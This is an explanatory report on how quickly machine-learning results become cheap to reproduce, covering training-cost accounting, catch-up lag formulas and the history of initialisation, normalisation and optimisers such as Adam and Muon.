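# How quickly machine-learning capabilities become cheap after they are first achieved, and what that means for timeline forecasts

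## What is being claimed when people say machine-learning feats soon become easy?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its leading results tend to be expensive at first. A laboratory may spend months and a large budget on something that one person can repeat on rented hardware a few years later. The best-known statement of this pattern is the fourth point of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

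Yudkowsky asked people to fill in N in this claim: one computer-science graduate can now do in a week anything that the whole research community could do at all with neural networks N or more years ago. The most common answer he got was five.

Yudkowsky got the five-year figure by asking on Twitter. He did not know the credentials of the people who replied, and he accepted the figure because it sounded about right from his own acquaintance with the field. Nobody had counted cases. He immediately added that the claim was not literally universal, "because reality is never that neat", and granted that some things still took a great deal of work in 2017, though he said those had been impossible in 2012. He later gave a looser version, that anything people can do at all is probably at most a few years from being easy. He was answering researchers who took the difficulty of their daily work as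 a sign that human-level AI was far away. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether it supports any conclusion about timing.

A single counterexample would refute the strict version, which covers "anything", but not the looser "probably at most a few years". The strict version has the advantage of making specific predictions. For example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, so by March 2028 a single graduate should be able to match it in a week. It is unclear, though, what would count as matching it. Downloading an equally capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody may copy and run) takes an afternoon. Training such a model from scratch is a very different task, and Yudkowsky limited the labour to one person for one week but set no limit on spending on computation.

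### How a network learns, and what the learning costs

A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. In a language model the formula takes in some text and gives out a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The parameters start out random and the predictions are worthless. The training program then feeds the network a batch of real text, checks its predictions against the tokens that actually came next, and boils the errors down to a single number, the loss. Next it computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. In the simplest method, each parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

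new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

With a gradient of 4 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter drops by 0.04. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, meaning the researcher picks it before training begins. Too large a rate makes the steps overshoot and the loss climb, while too small a rate makes the run take far longer than necessary. The program then repeats the process with a new batch, many thousands of times.

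Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text, about two for the prediction and four for the gradient. For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, and that was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

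Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. It needs no gradient, so the rule of thumb drops to about two operations per active parameter for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 74 billion operations per input or output token. A developer pays for a training run once, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used.

To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

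cost = training compute / (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main stage of training. This implies that the chips ran at about 23 per cent of the peak speed Denain and Wu give for low-precision arithmetic on the same chip, which is within the 15 to 35 per cent they assume for such training. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the main stage cost $5.3 million.

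### Four costs

That $5.3 million is one of four kinds of cost that people may mean when they say a result "cost" a certain amount or has become cheap.

Yudkowsky was talking about labour. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, counted 25 listed contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4. For the four large models they examined in detail, they estimated that researchers' and engineers' pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of development. These estimates are rough because, for most of the models, they had to guess how much of each contributor's time went into the project, anywhere from 5 to 80 per cent.

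Most headline figures refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. Even that run's cost depends on the accounting method. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final run at $40 million, counting electricity and the hardware's loss of value during the run. Buying that hardware would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on public cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those made with the method behind the $40 million figure. Someone repeating an old result on rented machines pays the rent rather than the purchase price, but a company that wants to be first may need the whole cluster.

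Before the final training run, developers run small-scale trials, make failed attempts and train models they never release. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the field, estimated the share of spending on research computing that went into final runs at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024 it was 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they went public in January 2026, it was 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. Total spending on research computing was therefore between four and ten times the spending on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller multiple, 1.2 to 4. The two estimates are broadly compatible, because Cottier and colleagues counted the computation used to develop a single model, whereas Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research computing, including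 basic research and synthetic data. The larger multiple seems the better guide to the cost of discovering how to do something new.

Denain and Wu reason that a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost, and should then spend a larger share of its research computing on final runs rather than experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites the same two companies as evidence that copying does not eliminate the need for experiments, because both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A company that knows a method works apparently still has much to learn about how to make it work.

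The price of each use is the cost that customers see. Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts shows that it is only loosely tied to the other costs. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing, $48 million on staff and $38 million on inference. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference. A model that was cheap to train can still be expensive to use. If the price per token is the same, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it replies costs a hundred times as much per question as one that replies in 100 tokens.

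DeepSeek's next model shows how much these measures can differ for a single result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, to reason at length before answering. The paper lists 147,000 chip-hours of training, or $294,000 at the same $2 rent, which a small company or a university department could afford. But the training started from the finished base model of DeepSeek-V3, and including the cost of that model raises the total to about $5.9 million, twenty times as much. Even this total covers only the official runs. DeepSeek stated that its V3 costs leave out earlier research and ablation experiments (tests that remove or revert one component to see how much it contributed), and the R1 figure excludes the team's preparatory work with a smaller model on older chips. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research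 computing as at the three companies above, the total would be between $26 million and $61 million, excluding salaries, though DeepSeek's real share may well be different. R1 therefore cost $294,000 or perhaps two hundred times that, depending on what one counts.

The cost of repeating the work depends on whether a team uses DeepSeek's base model, V3. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so a team that wanted to repeat only the reasoning training could download them and spend something like $294,000. Training a new base model, because the team distrusted V3 or wanted a better one, would cost millions of dollars.

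### The catch-up lag

The five-year claim is about a delay, and it needs a cost attached before anyone can test it. The catch-up lag is the time between the first achievement of a result and its achievement at a stated lower cost. Suppose that the cost falls by the same factor every year. After t years it equals the first cost divided by that factor raised to the power t. Setting this equal to the lower cost and solving for t gives

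lag = ln(first cost / later cost) / ln(yearly factor of decline)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousandfold fall the lag is 6.3 years if costs drop by a factor of 3 each year, 3.0 years at a factor of 10, and 1.8 years at a factor of 50.

The formula can also be solved for the yearly rate that Yudkowsky's five years would require. If a graduate can afford $4,000 of computing, the cost of GPT-4's final training run must fall ten-thousandfold from $40 million, or by a factor of 6.3 a year for five years. At a factor of 3 a year, the wait would be 8.4 years. An error in the yearly factor matters more than one in the starting cost, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. Starting from $100 million instead raises the required factor only to 7.6.

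The formula also assumes that cost declines steadily and that the two costs being compared are of the same kind. It is easy to violate the second assumption. Comparing the cost of a leader's whole research programme with that of a follower's final run would show a large fall in cost where none had happened. On the DeepSeek-R1 figures, the mismatch could reach a factor of 200, which would look like almost five years of progress at a factor of 3 a year.

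Some published lags are reported without any cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag at six to seven months for skill at cyber tasks. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. These delays matter to anyone worried about who will have a capability, but they measure only how long it took someone else to achieve a similar result, regardless of what they spent. A four-month gap between two very expensive models is not evidence that a graduate could have trained either.

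### First done, and cheaply done

While the cost of repeating a given result falls, the cost of leading the field has risen. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final training runs for the most compute-intensive models of their day had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) offers a simple explanation of how both trends can hold at once. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and everyone can get more performance for the money they already spend, which it calls the performance effect. In the paper's illustration, a developer with a large budget reaches a capability first. Further efficiency gains later bring that capability within a middling developer's budget, but by then the large developer has moved on to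 something better.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate both when anyone will first achieve a capability, at any price, and when it will cost less than some stated sum that a small company, a university or a single person can afford. The second date is the first plus the catch-up lag. A capability that first appears in 2030 at a cost of $1 billion would cost $1 million in 2033 if costs fell tenfold a year, or in 2036 if they fell threefold a year. The formula is used to calculate only this lag, and the 2030 date is an assumption.

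## How did better initialisation, activation functions and normalisation make deep networks easy to train?

Researchers once spent much of their effort on getting a neural network with many layers to learn at all. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by its parameters (here called weights), adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple curve, the activation function. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, observed that nobody seemed to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006. Every success since then had relied on a new way of choosing the starting weights or a new training procedure. The best-known procedure, unsupervised pre-training, first fitted each layer in turn to the patterns in its own input, then trained the whole network on the task. A few changes to the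 network, most of them a line or two of code, have since made such pre-training unnecessary for ordinary supervised training.

### Why depth was a problem

Training requires the gradient of the loss for every weight, including the weights in the first layer. The program works backwards from the output, and at each layer it multiplies the gradient by that layer's weights and by the slope of its activation function. A common choice of activation function was the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

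σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

The sigmoid's slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which never exceeds 0.25. If the weights don't change the size of the gradient, 20 layers of sigmoids multiply it by at most 0.25^20, or about 9 × 10^-13. With a gradient of 1 at the top of the network and a learning rate of 0.01, a first-layer weight of 0.1 should then change by at most about 9 × 10^-15. In 32-bit arithmetic, a change to 0.1 much smaller than a few billionths is lost to rounding, so the weight stays the same.

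Larger weights do not reliably fix the problem, because they also enlarge the sums that enter the sigmoid, and the curve is nearly flat for large inputs. At x = 5, its slope is 0.0066.

The signal can just as easily grow too large. If each layer multiplies it by 1.5, 50 layers multiply it by about 600 million. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) state in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that a factor of β at each layer becomes β^L after L layers. If β is above 1, the numbers eventually overflow and training diverges, and if it is below 1, training stalls. A deep network therefore needs a β very close to 1, both for the signal passing forward and for the gradient passing back.

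### Starting weights

One remedy is to choose random starting weights of the right size. Suppose that a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and that the weights are independent of the inputs and average zero. The variance of the sum is then

Var(y) = n × Var(w) × E[x²]

where E[x²] is the mean square of the inputs. If the activation function is roughly a straight line near zero, as tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) is, a weight variance of 1/n keeps the signal's size constant from layer to layer. The gradient imposes the same condition with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs. Glorot and Bengio's formula is a compromise between the two:

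Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

Programmers call it Glorot or Xavier initialisation, after Xavier Glorot. It was first used on networks that were not deep by later standards. Fleuret's *Parameter initialization* reproduces a passage in which Glorot and Bengio report that a tanh network of depth five, initialised this way, misclassified 50.47 per cent of test images of simple shapes, compared with 59.47 per cent for a support vector machine, a standard method that does not use deep networks.

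The derivation fails for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. About half of the sums are negative at the start of training, so a ReLU removes half of the signal's mean square. With a weight variance of 1/n, the mean square halves at every layer and is down to about 9 × 10^-16 of its first value after 50 layers. He and colleagues worked this out and doubled the variance to compensate:

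Var(w) = 2/n

For a layer with 512 inputs, this means weights with a standard deviation of 0.0625.

The calculation also explained why researchers at Oxford, known as the VGG team, could not train their deeper image networks when every layer's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in one ten-layer stack of this kind, the gradient reaching the second layer was about 17,000 times too small. The VGG team had worked around the problem by first training a shallower network and using its weights to start the deeper one. The new formula made this extra training unnecessary.

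He's rule for setting the starting weights made deeper networks trainable, but it did not noticeably improve the accuracy of a network that Glorot's rule could already train. On a 14-layer network, the two rules gave almost the same error, 33.90 and 33.82 per cent. In a 22-layer network, Glorot's rule leaves the signal's standard deviation about 2,000 times smaller than He's does. The network still learned with either rule, though it began to improve earlier with He's. At 30 layers the difference is a factor of about 33,000, and the network with Glorot's weights did not learn.

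### Activation functions

The ReLU has a slope of 1 for all positive inputs, so an active unit passes the gradient back without shrinking it. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks with plenty of labelled data reached their best performance without unsupervised pre-training. Pre-training could still help when most of the data was unlabelled.

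Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues reported the best-known speed-up in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), the paper that set off the wide adoption of deep learning for images. Their four-layer network reached a training error of 25 per cent on CIFAR-10, a small image collection, six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh. This shows that ReLUs made experiments quicker, but it is a single comparison on a small network, and it measured error on the training images, not on new ones. Multiplying a modern training budget by six would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the cost without ReLUs.

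Later activation functions brought smaller improvements. Kaiming He and colleagues let the network learn a slope for negative inputs instead of fixing it at zero, which cut the error of their 14-layer network from 33.82 to 32.64 per cent. The GELU, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, smooths the ReLU's corner. It multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so an input of 1 gives 0.84 and an input of −1 gives −0.16.

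The Llama family of language models uses SwiGLU, which multiplies two different weighted sums of the same input:

SwiGLU(x) = (xW₁) ⊙ SiLU(xW₂), where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Here W₁ and W₂ are two sets of weights and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Noam Shazeer, who introduced the function in 2020, did not explain why it worked and attributed its success to divine benevolence, but later developers could copy it without an explanation.

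### Batch normalisation

Good starting weights fix the scale of the signal only at the start. As the weights change, the scale can drift. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced at Google, corrects it at every step. For each number that a layer computes, the program collects the values from all the examples in the current batch, finds their mean μ and variance σ², and applies

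x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four examples produce the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can restore a different mean and scale if that lowers the loss. When the trained model is in use, fixed averages take the place of the batch's mean and variance, so that the answer for one input does not depend on which others happen to arrive with it.

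Ioffe and Szegedy report that in early experiments, when they left the calculation of the mean and variance out of the gradient, the model blew up. For example, suppose that a training step adds 1 to a constant in the layer. The normalisation then subtracts the same 1, so the output and the loss don't change, the next step adds another 1, and the constant grows for ever. Including μ and σ² in the gradient prevents this. Anyone who uses the published formula gets this correction without having to discover the problem.

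Normalisation also makes large learning rates safer. If all the weights of a layer double, the normalised output does not change and the gradient for those weights halves. So if a step makes the weights too large, the next steps are smaller.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on Inception, Google's image classifier, by counting the training steps each version needed to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy.

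| Version | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a still higher rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's main claim, 14 times fewer steps, compares the first row with the third. Batch normalisation alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came with a fivefold higher learning rate and half a dozen other changes, such as removing dropout (a technique that randomly switches off units during training) and shuffling the examples more thoroughly. But the original network's parameters overflowed at the higher learning rate, so batch normalisation deserves credit for more than the factor of 2.3. The factor of 14 is best read as the effect of a package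 that depended on batch normalisation. It also measures steps rather than financial cost, and normalisation adds some computation to each step.

A further test replaced the ReLUs with sigmoids, an older activation function. The original Inception then never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories, but batch normalisation overcame most of the sigmoids' disadvantage and raised accuracy to 69.8 per cent.

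He and colleagues published their starting weights in February 2015, the same month that Ioffe and Szegedy published batch normalisation. He's group, at Microsoft, used those weights and learned slopes, without batch normalisation, and got an error of 4.94 per cent on the ImageNet test, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's first five guesses. Ioffe and Szegedy got 4.82 per cent. Both results combine the predictions of several networks. At least for image networks of that depth, there was more than one way to make training work.

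### The dispute over why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. By this they meant that whenever the lower layers change, the inputs to the layers above them change too, so the upper layers must keep adapting.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained an image network with batch normalisation, adding random noise after each normalisation layer, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. This made the inputs to the upper layers less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the batch-normalised network without noise, and much better than the unnormalised one. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalised network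 prevented it from training.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the gradient for one layer changes when the layers below it update. This is a more direct measure of the supposed moving target than the mean and spread of the layer's inputs. Batch normalisation often made the change larger. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated with batch normalisation and almost identical without it.

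Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother as a function of the weights. The gradient then changes less over a given distance, so training can take larger steps. They measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of a step, and early in training the change was almost 100 times larger without batch normalisation. Other ways of rescaling the signal smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much, even though they did not control the signal's variance.

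*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another rival explanation besides smoothness, which is that normalisation separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, so training can adjust each on its own. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, treats smoothing and covariate shift as complementary views and smoothing as the easier one to test. This seems to give covariate shift too much credit. If the shift can grow while training improves, reducing it cannot be the main reason for the improvement, at least in the fairly small networks that Santurkar and colleagues examined. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), another textbook, still gives the original covariate-shift explanation without mentioning any doubt. Having the wrong explanation hardly matters to someone repeating a result, because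 the layer works just as well either way.

### Layer normalisation, RMSNorm and residual connections

Batch normalisation calculates its statistics across a batch, so it cannot work when training uses one example at a time, a drawback that *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out. Layer normalisation, also from 2016, avoids this by calculating the mean and variance across all the numbers that describe a single token. If 2, 4, 6 and 8 are four features of one token, the normalised values are the same as before, but they no longer depend on any other example. This suits text, where tokens differ greatly from one another. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, uses layer normalisation.

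RMSNorm (2019) leaves out the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = γx / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The four numbers become 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026), small language models with RMSNorm came within 0.7 per cent of the loss of those with layer normalisation, so subtracting the mean was apparently unnecessary. But it may have had a side benefit. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), it also stops the weights from drifting slowly towards negative values, and the drift is likely to return in models with RMSNorm.

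Residual connections attack the problem from another side. He and the same three colleagues introduced them in December 2015, after noticing that a plain network of 56 layers had a higher error than one of 20 layers even on its own training data. The plain networks already had batch normalisation, so the four researchers doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame. Their remedy was to have each block of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a replacement for it:

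output = x + F(x)

The slope of this expression is 1 + F′(x). However small F′ is, the 1 carries the gradient down through any number of blocks, and a block with nothing useful to add can output zero. With this change they trained a network of 152 layers.

Residual connections create a new problem, because the signal grows as it passes forward through the network. If each block adds a correction as large as its input, the variance of the signal doubles at every block and grows by a factor of about 10^15 over 50 blocks. If each block normalises its input first, so that every correction has a variance of about 1, the variance of the signal reaches only about 51 after 50 blocks. Residual connections and normalisation therefore work best together, and nearly all current language models use both.

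### Training without normalisation

By the early 2020s most practitioners regarded normalisation layers as indispensable. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, showed that large models can do without them. They plotted what layer normalisation did to the numbers passing through trained networks. About 99 per cent of the values went through along a nearly straight line, while the few extreme ones were squashed, so that the whole plot looked like the curve of tanh. They then replaced every normalisation layer with such a curve, which they called Dynamic Tanh or DyT:

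DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number, and DyT doesn't calculate a mean or a variance. In LLaMA-style language models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, DyT's loss was within 0.01 of RMSNorm's.

Many other curves work just as well. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried 16 of them in an image classifier, and 11 equalled or beat layer normalisation's accuracy of 82.3 per cent. One of the 11 simply limits values to the range from −1 to 1. But only five of the curves beat layer normalisation on the smaller of the two image generators tested. The best curve, which they named Derf, also matched layer normalisation in a language model with 124 million parameters.

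This freedom has limits. Training diverged when Zhu and colleagues removed the squashing and kept only the learned scale, and Chen and colleagues found that it also diverged with curves that grow too fast. DyT also did not work as a direct replacement for batch normalisation in older image networks. In an image Transformer that reached 82.3 per cent accuracy with layer normalisation, two earlier methods that rely only on careful starting weights, Fixup and SkipInit, reached 77.2 and 74.1 per cent.

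A 2026 study by Verma found further problems with DyT. When a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 1 million tokens of text, DyT lowered the loss on new text by 27.3 per cent, because it kept the model from memorising its training data. With 118 million tokens, DyT raised the loss by 18.8 per cent. In Llama-style models, two of six DyT runs failed to train.

*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) compared RMSNorm, DyT and Derf in a 1-billion-parameter model under two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. RMSNorm had the lowest loss under both. Derf's loss was 0.31 higher than RMSNorm's under AdamW, the usual choice, and 0.97 higher under the newer Muon. No run crashed, and the gap was still small after 100 steps, so a short trial run would have missed it. Lowering Derf's α from 0.5 to 0.3 removed about 80 per cent of the gap under Muon.

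Tuning may explain these failures better than short training does. The failed runs used at most about two tokens per parameter, but the 70-billion-parameter model of Zhu and colleagues saw only about three and had no such trouble. Zhu and colleagues chose α separately for each model size by training on 30 billion tokens for each setting they tried. One such trial uses 15 per cent of the tokens of the full run, whereas DyT cut training time by only 8.2 per cent in their benchmark. Removing normalisation therefore takes more compute than it saves unless the settings carry over from a smaller or earlier model. RMSNorm still requires less compute for somebody who wants the first attempt to work.

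Normalisation may also be needed for training but not afterwards. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a language model the size of GPT-2 with 25 normalisation layers. Over 5,000 further training steps, the experimenters replaced all of them with fixed scalings, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. A substitute used from the start of training did worse by about 0.11.

The experiments suggest that a deep network needs some way to keep the scale of its signals within bounds, but that no particular method was necessary. If Ioffe and Szegedy had never published, researchers would probably have made some progress with He's starting weights and residual connections, and somebody would have found another way to rescale the signal. But the alternatives may have been harder to find. Zhu and colleagues discovered DyT ten years after batch normalisation appeared, by studying what layer normalisation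 did in networks that already worked.

### From first paper to default setting

A specialist could use most of these techniques on the day they were published, since each fits into a few lines of code. For everyone else, the relevant date is when a common software library or standard design included the technique.

| Technique | First paper | In general use or built in | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
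| Glorot initialisation | 2010 | Default for ordinary layers in Keras, 2015 | 5 |
| Batch normalisation | 2015 | Default in most models by 2018 | 3 |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Inside PyTorch's ready-made Transformer layer, 2019 | 4 |
| Layer normalisation | 2016 | Inside the same PyTorch layer, 2019 | 3 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Ready-made layer in PyTorch, 2024 | 5 |

Keras and PyTorch are widely used libraries. The date for batch normalisation is the year Santurkar and colleagues described it as the default in most deep learning models, so the true wait may have been shorter. RMSNorm was also widely used before PyTorch included it. Zhu and colleagues list T5, LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language models that use it. The waits of three to five years measure how long a method took to become convenient, whereas Yudkowsky's claim, which also gives a figure of five years, is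 about how long a result takes to become cheap.

He initialisation never became the default everywhere. PyTorch has long drawn the weights of its ordinary layers with a variance of 1/(3n), a sixth of the variance that He and colleagues recommend for ReLUs. In a plain 50-layer ReLU network, ignoring the constants that each layer adds, this would shrink the signal's mean square to about 10^-39 of its initial value. Few users notice, because their networks have normalisation layers and residual connections, which make up for poor starting weights.

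Users of a standard design therefore no longer have to work out the size of the starting weights, pre-train the layers one by one or train a shallow network to initialise a deep one, though they still have to choose the learning rate. Batch normalisation has become a textbook exercise. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) builds the layer from scratch and checks it against PyTorch's one-line version, and the two agree to within 5 × 10^-7.

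## How much have better optimisers and automatic tuning saved?

Users of a standard network design still have to choose the learning rate, which is a setting of the optimiser. A better optimiser can save computation by reaching the same loss in fewer steps. It can also save trial runs if it works well without being tuned for the task. In most careful tests on language models, the saving from fewer steps is a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 over AdamW, the usual choice. A badly chosen learning rate can increase the computation needed by more than that.

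### From gradient descent to AdamW

In symbols, with w for a parameter, η for the learning rate and g for the gradient, plain gradient descent is:

w ← w − ηg

Each gradient comes from a single batch of examples, so it is noisy. Momentum replaces it with a running average of recent gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

w ← w − ηm

If β is 0.9, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the average. Noise that changes direction from step to step mostly cancels out.

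Both rules apply one learning rate to every parameter, which causes trouble when gradients differ greatly in size. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 100, another has a gradient of 0.01, and each should move by about 0.001 per step. The first needs a learning rate of 0.00001 and the second needs 0.1. Using the lower rate for both would move the second parameter by only a ten-millionth per step, while using the higher rate would move the first by 10. With millions of parameters, nobody can set a separate rate for each by hand.

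Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented in 2015, in effect sets them automatically. It keeps a second running average, of the squared gradient, and divides by its square root:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them after t steps to m̂ = m / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂^t). As in batch normalisation, ε prevents division by zero. On the first step m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the two parameters move by η × 100/100 and η × 0.01/0.01. With η at 0.001, both move by 0.001. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes the steps of gradient descent 1,000 times larger but doesn't change Adam's. A learning rate that worked for one network is therefore often a reasonable first guess for another.

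Adam still takes smaller steps when the gradient is unreliable. If the gradient alternates between 100 and −100, the size of m settles at about 5 while √v stays at 100, so the parameter moves by about 5 per cent of η each step.

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 0.1, weight decay removes one ten-thousandth of the parameter at each step. Because η and λ are multiplied, anyone who changes the learning rate usually has to adjust the weight decay too.

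### Muon

Adam treats each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024 in contests to train a model like GPT-2 as fast as possible, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength (its singular value). Muon takes the running average of the gradient matrix G and sets all of these strengths to about 1:

M ← βM + (1 − β)G

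M = UΣVᵀ

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηs UVᵀ

Here Σ holds the strengths, U and V hold the patterns, and s is a scale factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. For example, a gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) combines a pattern of strength 3, in which all four weights change by the same amount, with a pattern of strength 1, in which the diagonal weights change one way and the other two change the opposite way. Adam's first step changes all four weights by the same amount, so the weaker pattern disappears. Muon's first step has rows proportional to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain both patterns at equal strength.

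Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and then applies a polynomial to it five times. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, give the usual coefficients:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

A pattern of strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, which is close enough to 1 in practice. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two, but its extra matrix multiplications take time. Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network, so AdamW normally handles the rest, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

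### Tuning is a cost too

Testing every combination of five values for each of four settings takes 625 training runs. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched more efficiently and still trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours, to compare 11 optimisers. At $2 per GPU-hour that is about $60,000, even though their largest model had only 720 million parameters. This is a cost of the research programme, not of the final run, and a follower who copies good published settings avoids most of it.

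Nobody can afford hundreds of trial runs at the size of a leading model, so researchers tune a small model instead. But the best learning rate changes with model size. Maximal update parametrisation (μP), which Greg Yang and colleagues applied to large models in 2022, is a set of rules for correcting for this change.

Each unit in a network adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √d, which the usual rules for setting starting weights already correct for. The changes made in training do not cancel, because the gradient moves each weight in a direction that matches its input. Under Adam each weight moves by about the learning rate, η, so the unit's output changes by roughly η × d. Doubling the network's width at the same learning rate therefore doubles the change in every unit's output.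 To prevent this, μP makes Adam's learning rate for the inner layers inversely proportional to width, so a rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.0005 at width 2,048.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the corresponding rules for newer optimisers in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Muon's learning rate for a layer should be proportional to √(outputs/inputs), so it stays the same if the layer's inputs and outputs grow by the same factor. For deeper networks, they divide each residual block's output by the number of layers and adjust the learning rate to match.

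The possible saving is large. If the number of training tokens rises in proportion to the number of parameters, compute rises with the square of the model's size. A hundred trials on a model with 1 per cent of the parameters together use 1 per cent as much compute as the final run.

The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks trained for a fixed number of steps. Qiu and colleagues found that settings from width 256 were nearly optimal up to width 2,048, but warned that larger jumps may need a further correction. They cite a bigger study with Adam, which found that μP could set the learning rate considerably too high. μP also did not give them the right weight decay, which had to be inversely proportional to width. The method greatly narrows the search for good settings, though a cautious developer would still check them at an intermediate size.

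### How a weak baseline inflates a speed-up

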